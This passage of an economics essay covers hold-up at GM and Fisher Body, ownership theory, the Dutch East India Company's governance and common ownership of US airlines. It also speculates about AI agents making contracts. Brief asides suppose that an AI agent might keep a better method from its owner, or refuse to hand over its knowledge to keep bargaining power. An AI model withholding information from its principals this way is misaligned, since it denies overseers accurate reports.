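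The price GM paid for Fisher Body doesn't establish whether there was a hold-up. Klein calculates that the brothers received about $65 million for a stake in assets with a book value of $28.6 million, but Fisher Body's shares traded well above book value. On Freeland's figures, GM gave $136 million of its own shares for Fisher Body shares with a market value of $92.3 million. GM may have paid part of the $44 million premium to end a hold-up, but it would also have paid something to keep the brothers and deprive its rivals of Fisher bodies.

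The remaining dispute is mostly about what counts as hold-up. Klein defines it as using a partner's specific investments and the gaps in a contract to take some of the partner's return. That definition makes it difficult to distinguish hold-up from tough bargaining over something the parties never settled. Coase called the Flint quarrel a normal business dispute. Klein later proposed that an earlier hold-up occurred in 1922, over six plants near Chevrolet factories. GM financed three of the plants. Brooks replies that nothing in the contract obliged Fisher Body to pay for all six, so sharing the cost was a reasonable outcome.

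The law professor Victor Goldberg doubts that the contract was legally binding, arguing that Fisher Body had promised nothing definite. Benjamin Klein answers that both companies behaved as if the contract bound them (Peter Klein's blog post *GM-Fisher*, 2008, reprints abstracts of both arguments). If Goldberg is right, the agreement lasted for years though no court could have enforced it.

The example still shows that a contract can fail to settle a decision worth millions, and that ownership can settle it. GM announced the Flint plant within weeks of the purchase. But it doesn't show that hold-up usually forces companies to combine. Coase's counterexample is A. O. Smith, which made car frames in a highly automated plant in Milwaukee, with much of its equipment built specifically for GM. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without GM buying the supplier.

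### What the purchase could not transfer

GM's purchase of Fisher Body put the factories under one owner but left the brothers with their own goals, so it was not a merger in Dai's sense. Oliver Williamson, whose theory Freeland summarises, thought that common ownership helps because courts hear disputes between companies but generally refuse to hear disputes within one. Managers can then settle a quarrel by giving an order. Orders worked for the plant at Flint but not for the brothers' knowledge.

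The Fisher brothers lost their fortune in the stock market crash. In March 1934 they threatened to leave GM together unless it gave them options to buy GM shares at a fixed price. They had deliberately kept the body division apart from the rest of the company, and after eight years GM's managers still didn't know how to run it. GM's executives considered the demand almost a hold-up but gave in, granting options on 100,000 shares from their own holdings. The brothers could use only a third of the options each year, which gave them a reason to stay.

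Klein values the options at about $1.1 million, which is small compared with the 1926 purchase price. He adds that the brothers broke no contract, since they no longer had one. But their threat worked because GM had bought Fisher Body's assets without acquiring the knowledge it needed. Freeland concludes that the purchase may have made GM more vulnerable, since few of the independent body makers it could have turned to were left by then.

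### Why ownership affects investment

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of what ownership adds to an incomplete contract. The owner of an asset has residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about it. These rights matter even if the owner never uses them against anyone, because they determine what each side would have if negotiations failed, and this affects who is willing to invest.

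Suppose A can spend 6 learning to use a machine better, which would add 10 to what A and B produce together. No court can check how much A has learned, so A and B can't write a contract that pays A for it. They will bargain over the 10 once it exists. If neither can get any of it without the other, they split it evenly. A would get 5, which is less than the 6 it would spend, so it doesn't invest, and the two miss out on a joint gain of 4.

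If A owns the machine and could realise 8 of the 10 by working alone, it starts the bargaining from 8 and gets half of the remaining 2, for a total of 9. A therefore invests and comes out 3 ahead, while B gains 1. A would still invest with a weaker outside option. If it could realise x alone, it would receive x + (10 − x)/2, or 5 + x/2, which is more than its investment of 6 whenever x is above 2.

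A merged agent would invest regardless of who had owned the machine before, because it bears the full cost of 6, receives the full 10, and has nobody to bargain with. It would invest even if its goal gave A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, provided that it could move money freely between them. It might then give A all the money, but it would still want the total to be as large as possible.

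Ownership can't reproduce this result when both sides have something to contribute. Suppose B can also spend 6 on its own training, which adds a separate 10 that depends on both B's skills and the machine. If A owns the machine, B can realise none of that 10 alone, so it gets 5, less than the training costs, and doesn't invest. If B owns the machine, B invests but A doesn't. If they own it jointly and neither can use it without the other's consent, neither has an outside option and neither invests.

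| Who controls the machine | A invests | B invests | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 4 |
| B | no | yes | 4 |
| Both, by consent | no | no | 0 |
| A merged agent | yes | yes | 8 |

If A's training were worth more than B's, A should own the machine, but they would still lose the value of B's training. The example also assumes that nobody can check the investment. If a court could see that A had spent the 6, B could agree to pay 3 of it, and each would end up 2 ahead. Anyone can check the cost of a factory, which is why GM could finance three of the plants near Chevrolet. The theory therefore fits the brothers' knowledge of the body business better than the plant at Flint.

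### Could AI agents write nearly complete contracts?

Some of the gaps in the 1919 contract look easy to fill in hindsight. Klein suggests that a price formula tied to sales might have dealt with Fisher Body's unexpectedly high returns. Another clause could have required Fisher Body to build beside any new GM factory at GM's expense. Neither clause would have taken more than a paragraph, so the parties lacked foresight more than drafting time. AI agents that forecast better would therefore leave fewer gaps of this kind.

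They would also have less trouble with complexity. Twenty conditions that may or may not hold can combine in more than a million ways. No lawyer would write a clause for each combination, but a program could calculate the payments for all of them. Researchers have begun to let language models write contracts for one another, in settings much simpler than the car industry.

Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete. The world has more contingencies than any fixed model can list, and the machines add new ones by acting. If each agent's plan depends on what a thousand other agents will invent next year, each may face as much uncertainty as before even if they all forecast better. The agents may then need residual control rights for the same reason people do.

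Checking performance is also difficult. An AI agent's owner could record every step of its work, which no employer can do with a person's thoughts, and this would make many kinds of effort easier to put in a contract. But the record may not reveal a better method that the agent noticed and kept to itself. A rival may also refuse to open its records because they contain the knowledge it sells, and an agent in the Fisher brothers' position would have good reason to keep its partner ignorant.

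Two agents could instead let an arbitrator decide whatever their contract leaves open. The 1919 contract already required binding arbitration for disputes about costs. An AI arbitrator could do more, such as choosing the plant site that maximises the two companies' combined profit and then setting compensation for the one that loses. In effect, the agents would merge their goals for a few decisions while keeping their own assets, and their own goals for everything else. The arbitrator would still need to know what each site costs, but Fisher Body would have had reason to exaggerate the cost of leaving Detroit, and GM the savings at Flint.

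### Cheaper markets and cheaper management

In Coase's theory, the size of companies depends on two costs, and AI could reduce both. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) consider what happens to markets when AI agents search, communicate and make contracts on people's behalf. The title refers to the possibility that transaction costs will fall dramatically. In workshop slides on the same research, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explain that this could happen because many of these costs are the cost of human labour. An agent can compare forty suppliers in minutes for a buyer who would never spend a week doing it.

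On its own, this change would lead companies to buy more from outsiders and do less themselves, but easier searching also creates new problems. Shahidi and colleagues mention that markets may become congested, for example if every buyer's agent sends requests to every seller, and that sellers may make prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. A user may also be unable to tell whom an agent is working for. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives the example of an agent that finds a satisfactory price but may have had a reason to promote sponsored products. Cheaper contracts between agents don't remove this agency cost between an agent and its user.

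Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the cost of running things from the centre to fall as well. They apply the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to a headquarters with two local managers, such as those running two cafés in a chain. If a manager owns her café and its ovens, she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge also raises what she could earn without the chain. If headquarters owns the cafés and ovens, it can coordinate the cafés better.

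Their model compares these advantages with two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable extra investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the value of a manager's extra investment that she could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could realise half the value alone, coordination would have to make investment more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she could realise only a tenth, 1.3 times would be enough. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, which are sufficient but not necessary.

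The formula applies only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. When managers can't pass on their knowledge, local ownership is better in the model, because headquarters can't use an oven unless the manager cooperates. AI changes this by turning more of that knowledge into data that a company can copy and own. It also lets headquarters handle more information at once. With eleven cafés and α at 0.5, the threshold for λ falls from 8.8 to 1.6 if headquarters can coordinate all eleven cafés instead of only two. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger companies and less freedom for local managers.

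The early evidence they cite is suggestive. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to direct when each shop baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart gave its headquarters a live view of sales in every store. But these companies directed people and shops they already controlled. An independent, self-interested AI agent might refuse to hand over its knowledge, because once headquarters has a copy, the agent has nothing left to bargain with. Some decisions will also stay local for physical reasons, such as the delay in sending instructions from Earth to a rover on Mars.

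The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines a company like Dai's in which the chief executive is also an AI, and copies of it replace all the middle managers. The copies would share what they learn with almost no loss, so companies would probably grow much larger. The author doesn't think one company must take over the economy, because internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside check. He gives the whole picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Shareholders would still have to trust an executive that knows far more about the business than they do.

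## The Dutch East India Company: shares, locked-in capital and owners with different aims

Since the first large companies, shareholders have had trouble trusting managers who know more than they do. In March 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, chartered the Dutch East India Company (VOC). Merchants in several Dutch ports had been sending rival fleets to Asia since 1595. Investors financed each fleet for a single voyage and shared the proceeds when the ships came home. One expedition that returned in 1599 made a 399% profit, according to *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (de Jongh, 2010). But the rivals bid up spice prices in Asia and undercut each other at home, and the States General wanted one strong company to fight Spain and Portugal overseas.

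The charter gave the rivals a joint monopoly for 21 years and let them keep separate offices, which fitted out their own ships. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009) gives the terms in English. Amsterdam had to provide half the investment but got only 8 of the 17 seats on the central board. The seventeenth seat rotated among the other offices, so Amsterdam could never outvote the others combined. Any resident could invest any amount, and the public subscribed about 6.4 million guilders.

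### Investors who could sell but not withdraw

The charter promised that investors could withdraw their capital after ten years. Until then, they could sell their shares. Buyer and seller went to the company's office, where a bookkeeper moved the shares from one account to the other. If an investor sold her shares to a neighbour for 3,000 guilders, the neighbour paid her, so the company did not have to raise the money by, say, selling part of a ship.

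The founders expected the proceeds of each fleet to pay for a later one. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2012), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, show that this plan soon failed. Ships spent more than three years away on average and came back worn out, and by 1609 the fighting in Asia was costing over 400,000 guilders a year. Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded one of the fleets, came home in 1608 and argued that the company needed a permanent base in Asia. He also saw that investors had little reason to pay for one if the company was going to close in 1612.

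Suppose a fort costs 100 and saves 30 a year for six years, or 180 in total, ignoring interest. Investors who will withdraw their capital after two years get back only 60, so they refuse to build it. If the capital has to stay in the company but investors can sell their shares, those who leave after two years can find a buyer willing to pay for the remaining 120 of savings, so they want the fort too.

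Matelieff recommended ignoring the promised liquidation. Isaac le Maire, a former director, protested to the government in 1609 that this would be illegal and unfair. He was also secretly planning a rival company. He and several partners sold large numbers of shares they did not own, for delivery later, hoping the price would fall before they had to buy them. De Jongh explains that le Maire wanted to push the price below the amount investors had originally paid. Shareholders would then have gained more by demanding a refund in 1612 than by selling, and their demands would have forced the company to close. The price fell from 212% of the original investment in 1607 to 126% in 1609, but a dividend then pushed it up again, which bankrupted several of his partners.

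In July 1612 the States General allowed the company to skip the liquidation. By then the directors had awarded dividends of 162.5%, which equals a full refund plus 6.25% a year for ten years. They offered most of this in mace, pepper and nutmeg. Many investors refused the spices and had to wait years for cash. The directors told investors who still wanted to leave to sell their shares on the exchange.

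De Jongh has no doubt that this violated the charter. The coalition held together, although its members wanted to leave, because the government that had granted the right to withdraw declined to enforce it. Nobody in 1602 had agreed to permanent capital. Gelderblom and colleagues argue that the breach also prevented the company from raising more share capital. Investors who had lost one promised right were unlikely to subscribe again without firm guarantees.

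The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, repeatedly raised new money from investors and made its capital permanent only in 1657. Dari-Mattiacci (2017), in *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation*, argues that the lack of permanent capital held back the company's investment in Asia, because whoever paid for a fort would be helping the subscribers to the next venture. The Dutch company had as many as 100 ships stationed in Asia by the end of the 17th century. These ships handled security and trade between Asian ports, so the ships that sailed to Europe could turn around faster.

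Comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of company law, because the countries also differed in politics. English investors kept their right to withdraw partly to protect themselves from a monarch who might take the profits. The English did well enough at first, with average dividends of 174% on their voyages of 1609 to 1612. Lock-in made the Dutch coalition stronger, which harmed the people it attacked, since much of the investors' capital paid for military action. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pietersz Coen, set out to control the spice trade by conquering the Moluccas, and he did so with extreme violence.

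### Keeping an owner's creditors out

A company can also lose capital even when none of its owners wants to leave. Suppose Anna owns a tenth of a company with ten ships and owes a moneylender for her house. If the law treats the ships as partly hers, the moneylender can claim one when she fails to pay. The other owners then lose a ship in the middle of the season because of her personal debt.

Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, use the term entity shielding for rules that protect a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. In the weak form, typical of modern partnerships, the firm's own creditors have first claim on its assets. Anna's moneylender has to wait until the company has paid its suppliers, but he may still be able to force it to pay out her share. The strong form, which business corporations have, removes this power as well. The moneylender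 can take Anna's shares and sell them or collect the dividends, but he can't force the company to sell its ships to pay him.

Limited liability is better known and works in the opposite direction, by protecting Anna's house from the company's creditors. Hansmann and colleagues think entity shielding matters more, because firms have prospered without limited liability but almost no significant modern firm lacks entity shielding. Entity shielding lets a rope maker who gives the company credit consider only the company's finances, not the private debts of a thousand investors. Buyers of shares can ignore those debts too, which makes the shares easier to sell and locked-in capital easier to accept.

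Owners could hardly create this protection by contract, because each would have to persuade every personal creditor to give up any claim on the company. Suppose Anna is one of ten equal owners, and a waiver from her moneylender would save the company 20 in interest but add 5 to the cost of her own loan. Her share of the saving is only 2, so she borrows without the waiver and hopes the other owners obtain theirs. Nobody can check every private loan, especially if the owners keep changing.

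The law therefore has to bind the moneylender without his consent. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017) describes the legal innovation behind permanent capital as essentially a property right that the corporation itself holds. The two copies who want one computer would face the same difficulty. If A and B agreed to pool the machine, A's other creditors could still take it unless a court with power over those creditors recognised the pool as a separate owner.

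Entity shielding also lets dishonest owners hide assets. A person or company close to bankruptcy can move property into another firm, where existing creditors can't reach it, and borrow against it again. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) gives the example of Enron, an American energy company that created over a thousand subsidiary entities to take on debt that outsiders found hard to see.

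### Directors who earned more when costs rose

Before 1602, a director who treated investors badly soon had to ask them for money for another voyage. The VOC's directors held office for life, and the investors had no meeting at which to vote. The charter required a general audit after ten years and again at the end of its term, but the directors avoided it in both 1612 and 1622.

The directors' pay made things worse, because they received 1% of the cost of fitting out the ships as well as 1% of the proceeds of the return cargoes. If a fleet cost 1.3 million guilders when 1 million would have been enough, the directors as a group earned 13,000 for the outward voyage instead of 10,000. A director who sold the company its rope or salt beef could gain much more. New directors in most of the offices had to own shares worth at least 6,000 guilders, but this was less than 0.1% of the company's capital.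 If a director with the minimum holding overcharged the company by 1,000 guilders, he lost less than 1 guilder through his own shares.

In 1622 a group of investors who held nearly 40% of the capital published a series of pamphlets accusing the directors of buying silk from the company for a third less than merchants would have paid and reselling it at once. The investors also complained that directors sold supplies to the company at inflated prices, built needlessly large ships and spread false rumours to profit from trading its shares. The directors replied that nothing in the charter stopped them from doing business with the company, and they did not deny trading the shares.

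Anonymous pamphlets written during a fight over a new charter are poor evidence of how much the directors took. The pay rule is better evidence, because it gave the directors a clear incentive to overspend. The investors also did better than they claimed. De Jongh reports dividends worth about 7.5% a year over the first charter, while short-term interest rates fell from about 8% to 5.5%. Some of the money the investors did not receive had been spent on war. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2010), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, point out that the directors served both the shareholders and the States General, and usually put the States General first.

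Being able to sell only partly protected investors. Someone who had put in 3,000 guilders could have sold for 7,500 in 1620 but only 4,950 in 1622, because the share price fell from 250% to 165% of the original investment. Bad management lowers the price buyers will pay, and only investors who sell before the news gets out escape the loss.

The new charter of 1623 let large shareholders nominate candidates for director and set up a committee of nine to supervise the board. It also ended the commission on fitting out ships. But the directors found ways around many of the reforms. English shareholders had more power because they elected their directors every year, though for decades they found it much harder to sell their shares. The English company also had to keep them satisfied because it repeatedly needed to ask them for money. Because the Dutch company's capital was locked in, its directors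 could plan for the long term, but they did not face the same pressure to satisfy shareholders.

### How owners with different aims can agree

A company with a thousand owners has to choose one policy for all of them. Suppose Anna and Pieter each own half of a company with 100 in cash. It can pay the money out now or invest it in a voyage that is certain to return 120 in a year. Anna wants to spend her money today, while Pieter is saving for his old age. Anyone can lend or borrow at 5%.

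At that rate, 120 in a year is worth about 114 today. Anna votes for the voyage even though she hates waiting, because she can sell her half for 57 now instead of receiving 50. Pieter also votes for it, because he will have 60 in a year, whereas 50 paid out now and lent at 5% would grow to only 52.50. They want the same policy although neither cares what the other wants.

Economists call this shareholder unanimity. If Anna and Pieter merged their goals, they would have to bargain over how to weight them. As shareholders, they each receive a fixed fraction of the company's value, so both want that value to be as high as possible, and each can spend the proceeds as they like. *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois, 2026) reports a related argument by the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel that shareholders should have the votes because they, unlike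 workers or managers, have no aim within the company besides raising its value.

Full agreement among owners requires demanding conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that owners can buy and sell every kind of income the company's decisions affect, at every date and in every circumstance. Markets must also be competitive, so that the company is too small to change the prices its owners pay. The owners must all expect the same results from any given policy, and value the company only for what its proceeds will buy.

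For example, if Anna can't borrow money or sell her shares, she may prefer 50 now to 60 in a year. If the ship might sink and nobody sells insurance, an owner with all her savings in the voyage may oppose a gamble that an owner with a hundred other investments would favor.

Market power creates a different conflict. Suppose the company is the only seller of pepper and has no costs. At a price of 50 it sells 50 sacks and earns 2,500, and at 40 it sells 60 sacks and earns 2,400. An owner with 10% of the shares who buys no pepper wants a price of 50. Another owner with 10% who buys two sacks wants a price of 40, because it costs her 10 in profit but saves her 20 on pepper. In a competitive market she would pay the same for pepper whatever her company did, so she would want it to earn as much as possible. Owners with shares in a rival firm also care about prices because one firm's price affects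 the other's profit.

The VOC was far from meeting these conditions. It had a legal monopoly, and some of its directors were also its customers and suppliers. Le Maire, one of its largest shareholders, wanted to compete with it. The States General held a small stake and cared about fighting Spain.

Self-regarding goals can also violate the last condition. Suppose copy A owns shares in a company that holds the computer A wants. A may vote for the company to give it the computer even when another use would earn more. A would support the more valuable use only if it could later buy the computer with its share of the money.

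### Why owners tend to have similar interests

Owners who disagree have to reach decisions by voting and bargaining. Hansmann counts such collective decisions among the costs of ownership, along with the risk that owners bear and the difficulty of controlling managers. He argues that investors, workers, suppliers or customers could each own a firm. The groups that don't own the firm have to deal with it by contract, which has its own costs. Competition tends to favour the form of ownership with the lowest total cost.

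In an earlier book, *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Hansmann found that ownership usually goes to a group whose members have similar interests. Workers own many firms, but mostly ones where they do similar jobs, such as law firms owned by their partners. Farmers' cooperatives often handle a single crop. If an airline's pilots, mechanics and cabin crew owned it with equal votes, any two groups could raise their own wages at the expense of the third. They would face the same shifting majorities as Hanson's three clans. Investors have less to fight over, because every share receives the same dividend.

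Investors may own so many companies because they have similar interests, but Langlois also describes Williamson's argument that investors need control because contracts protect them poorly. Managers can spend an investor's money on almost anything, while a supplier can at least negotiate safeguards for a particular machine. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell how much each contributes just from how common investor ownership is.

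### Four owners and effort that nobody can see

Owners who agree on what the company should do may still leave the work to each other. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose four people own a firm equally, and each can make an effort that costs 1 and adds 3 to their joint output. They can all see the total but not who contributed to it. An owner who makes the effort receives a quarter of the 3 it adds, or 0.75. This is less than the effort costs, so she doesn't make it, and neither do the others. If all four worked, as a merged agent would, they would produce 12 and each would end up 2 better off.

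Dividing the output differently won't solve the problem if the four always share out exactly what they produce. When one of them slacks, output falls from 12 to 9. The slacker saves 1, so she must lose at least 1 in pay to be deterred. Nobody knows who slacked, so every owner's pay must fall by at least 1. Total pay would then fall by at least 4 while output falls by only 3, so the team must destroy the difference or give it to somebody else.

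Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider who does none of the work. The four keep everything if they produce 12, and the outsider takes everything if they produce less. An owner who slacks now loses 3 to save 1, so she works as long as she expects the others to. The outsider can charge an upfront fee for agreeing to this. The team could not get the same result by promising to destroy its output after a shortfall, because all four would then prefer to share the 9 they had produced.

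The outsider makes money when the team fails, so he could secretly offer one owner 2.50 to slack. She would be 0.50 better off than if she worked, and he would collect 9 at a cost of 2.50. The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984. The contract also punishes the owners when bad luck, such as a storm, reduces output. And if an owner expects another to slack, she has no reason to work either, because the outsider will take whatever she produces.

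Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had suggested another solution ten years before Holmström. One person watches the team, pays its members according to what they contribute, and keeps the remaining profit. The profit gives this person a reason to watch carefully, but the arrangement works only if watching reveals who did what. The VOC's investors had a claim on the profit and did none of the work, but the directors refused to show them the accounts.

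## US airlines with the same shareholders: giving weight to a rival's profit

The States General ended the rivalry among Dutch merchants by chartering a single company with a monopoly. Investors can get part of the same effect by buying shares in competing companies, which economists call common ownership. Suppose a pension fund owns 20% of Airline A and 20% of Airline B. If A cuts its fares to win passengers from B, the fund gains on its A shares but loses on its B shares, so it may prefer that A keep its fares unchanged.

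Cross-shareholding means rivals own part of each other. If A owns 20% of B, every $100 B earns is worth $20 to A, which gives A a reason to compete less aggressively with B, whoever A's shareholders are. A stake can also be one-way, like Microsoft's in OpenAI.

Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, credit Ariel Rubinstein and Menahem Yaari with observing in 1983 that two investors who own competing firms could buy stakes in each other's firms and collect monopoly profits. A year later, Julio Rotemberg pointed out that investors who only want to spread their risks have the same incentive. Few people worried about this until large fund managers acquired large stakes in most listed American companies. The three largest managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known for index funds, which buy every company on a list.

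### From shareholdings to a profit weight

The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out the standard formula in 2000. They assumed that a firm's managers maximise a weighted sum of what its shareholders earn from all their holdings, with more weight on the shareholders who have more control. With two firms, j and k, firm j then maximises

π_j + λ·π_k,

where π_j and π_k are the two firms' profits. The profit weight λ is how much firm j values one unit of k's profit against one unit of its own, so 0 is full rivalry and 1 is full pooling. It depends on who owns what:

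λ = Σ γ_ij·β_ik / Σ γ_ij·β_ij.

Both sums run over all the shareholders i of firm j. The cash-flow right β_ij is the fraction of j's profit that belongs to shareholder i, and β_ik is i's fraction of k's profit. The control right γ_ij is i's share of the influence over what j does. The numerator is the total weight that j's shareholders put on k's profit, and the denominator is the weight they put on j's own. Most studies assume that control is proportional to the number of shares.

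Suppose the fund owns 20% of each airline, a founder owns another 20% of A and none of B, and thousands of small investors own the rest of A. The fund adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to both the numerator and the denominator of λ. The founder adds nothing to the numerator and 0.04 to the denominator. The small investors' holdings are negligible once squared, so λ = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5.

If the founder sells out to small investors, λ rises to nearly 1, although the fund still owns only a fifth of A. λ can reach 2 if the fund holds 10% of A and 20% of B and all the other shareholders are small. A would then give up 100 of its own profit to earn B anything over 50, at the expense of the investors who own the other 90% of A. They are unlikely to all accept this, so the formula probably exaggerates the power of one large shareholder among many small ones. Cross-shareholding doesn't raise this problem. If A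 owns 20% of B, A's own income includes a fifth of B's profit, so λ is 0.2.

Ederer and Tecu report that Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson calculated the weight for pairs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most of these pairs don't compete. The figures come from the formula, so they measure the incentive and not what the companies did. The calculation also leaves out founders and other owners who don't file reports as large institutions. Later research found that between 10% and 20% of firms have such an owner, or an activist investor, among their largest shareholders.

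### What the weight does to prices

Suppose A and B are the only airlines on a route, flying costs them nothing, and the price of a seat is 100 minus the total number they sell. If A sells q_A seats and B sells q_B, the price is 100 − q_A − q_B. One more seat earns A the price of that seat. It also lowers the price of every other seat by 1, which costs A q_A on its own sales and costs B q_B, a loss that A counts at λ·q_B. A therefore keeps adding seats until

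100 − q_A − q_B = q_A + λ·q_B.

B makes the same calculation, so both sell the same number, q. The equation becomes 100 − 2q = (1 + λ)q, so q = 100/(3 + λ).

| λ | Seats per airline | Price | Profit of both airlines | Passengers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 2,449 | 1,633 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The passengers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. Moving from full rivalry to full pooling raises the airlines' profit by 278 and lowers the passengers' gain by 972. A weight of 0.5 on the rival's profit raises the airlines' profit by 227, so owners can get most of the increase without anything close to a complete merger.

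At λ = 1 both airlines maximise π_A + π_B, as Dai's single successor would with equal weights. At λ = 0.5 they have merged their goals only partly, because each airline still gives its own profit twice the weight of the other's. The shareholders' goals haven't changed. The fund still wants money for itself, and its interests cover both airlines only because it owns shares in both.

Giving weight to another player's payoff can solve a commitment problem without any promise. In the dilemma of the two copies, a player who values the other's payoff at λ gets 3 + 3λ from joint cooperation and 5 from defecting while the other cooperates. If λ is above two thirds, cooperating is better whether the other player cooperates or defects. For the same reason, researchers have tried giving learning agents a share of each other's rewards.

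A weight between 0 and 1 can make an explicit cartel harder to sustain, though. Suppose the airlines agree to charge the monopoly price and to return to competing if either one cheats. With λ at 0, the return to competition would cut each airline's profit from 1,250 to 1,111. With λ at 0.5, it would cut profit only to 1,224, a much weaker punishment. But cheating is also less tempting, because the cheat counts half of its rival's loss, so Ederer and Tecu consider the overall effect on collusion ambiguous.

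Passengers have no say in this arrangement. A successor that gave them the same weight as the airlines would charge nothing for a seat, since flying costs nothing in the example. Some shareholders can lose as well. If A gives B's profit a weight of 0.5 but B gives A's profit a weight of 0, A sells 20 seats and B sells 40 at a price of 40. B's profit rises to 1,600 while A's falls to 800. The fund, with 20% of both, is about 36 better off than under full rivalry. A's founder, with 20% of A alone, is about 62 worse off and has good reason to fight the fund over A's strategy.

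Shared ownership sometimes benefits outsiders. Suppose A could spend 100 on research that would earn it 80 and, because B could copy the results, earn B another 60. A wouldn't do the research if it counted only its own profit, but with λ at 0.5 it values the result at 110 and goes ahead. Ángel López and Xavier Vives found in a model of this kind that common ownership raises innovation and output only when enough of the benefit spills over to rivals. Common ownership makes an invention less attractive if it would mostly take customers from a rival.

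### The dispute over airline fares

*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, was the first test of the theory on real prices. It used quarterly fares on US airline routes from 2001 to 2014. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. A route split equally between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. For each airline, the paper's modified index adds the product of the two shares multiplied by λ, the weight that airline gives to its rival's profit. If λ is 0.5 for both airlines, this adds 2 × 0.5 × 50 × 50 = 2,500 points to the two-airline route.

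On the average route in 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points to the modified index. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, a merger that added 200 points in an already concentrated market was presumed harmful. Fares rose on a route when the modified index rose, and the three economists estimated that average fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate owners.

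Higher fares might have attracted the funds, rather than the funds raising fares. To address this, Azar and his co-authors used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The purchase combined the two firms' airline shares for reasons unrelated to fares. It raised common ownership more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on those routes.

The index has a flaw that this doesn't fully remove. It contains market shares, which depend on prices. If A cuts its fares and takes passengers from B, the index changes even if nobody has traded any airline stock. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi tested which component produced the result. The index still had a large positive correlation with fares when they combined the real market shares with made-up ownership, but the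 correlation disappeared when they combined the real ownership with made-up market shares.

The first of these tests is the stronger criticism, because a measure of common ownership shouldn't predict fares when the ownership data are fake. The second is less convincing because scrambling the market shares also scrambles which airlines count as important rivals on each route in the index.

Dennis and his co-authors also questioned how the original study measured control. It counted only the shares that funds reported having the right to vote, and funds report this inconsistently. Shareholders can also influence a company by talking to its managers or threatening to sell. When Dennis and his co-authors allowed for these channels, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. In half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was operating under bankruptcy protection. The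 original study assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders still had full control and a full claim on its profits. Dropping either assumption makes the correlation much weaker.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu published replies in 2018 and 2021. Ederer and Tecu say that the final version of the critique no longer includes several claims answered in the first reply. They also concede that the original study only partly dealt with the problem of market shares. Tecu co-wrote both the airline study and the survey, so this concession deserves more weight than the survey's generally favourable view of the evidence.

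Economists have since mostly stopped using the index. Instead, they model how airlines would set prices at different values of λ and see which value best fits the actual fares. Two such studies support an effect, but the one by Azar and Ricardo Ribeiro finds it substantially smaller than the ownership formula implies. In a third, by Hector Ruiz-Pérez, the model that best fits the data is one in which airlines consider their owners' other holdings when deciding which routes to enter, then set fares purely for their own profit. That division is plausible because senior managers, who meet the shareholders, decide which routes to open, while junior staff and software adjust fares every day.

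The largest fund managers may not be the main cause of higher fares. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives found that common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, while common ownership by other shareholders was associated with higher ones. Their explanation is that the three own shares in almost every industry, including companies that buy plane tickets. In the example above, full pooling earns the airlines 278 and costs their customers 972. If the fund owns an equal stake in companies that bear more than 29% of the customers' loss, it earns more when the airlines compete. A fund that owns little besides airlines doesn't have this reason to prefer lower fares.

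Results from other industries are just as mixed. One study found that banks with common owners pay lower interest on deposits, and another found no significant link. Breakfast cereal prices fit ordinary profit maximisation better than a model in which firms give full weight to their owners' other holdings, but they don't rule out a smaller weight. Makers of generic drugs are less likely to enter a market when they have more owners in common with the brand-name producer. Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino estimate that common ownership wasted between 3.5% and 13.2% of the total value that American public companies created in 2021. But their model assumes that firms act on their owners' other interests, which is the point in dispute for airlines. Overall, the evidence fits a weight somewhat above zero in some industries and well below what the formula predicts.

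### How a fund's interests could reach managers

Fares are set by airline managers, who have their own aims and may not follow a fund's wishes. The VOC's directors ignored investors who held nearly 40% of the capital. Unless something leads managers to act on the fund's interests, λ is only the weight the owners would like them to give a rival's profit.

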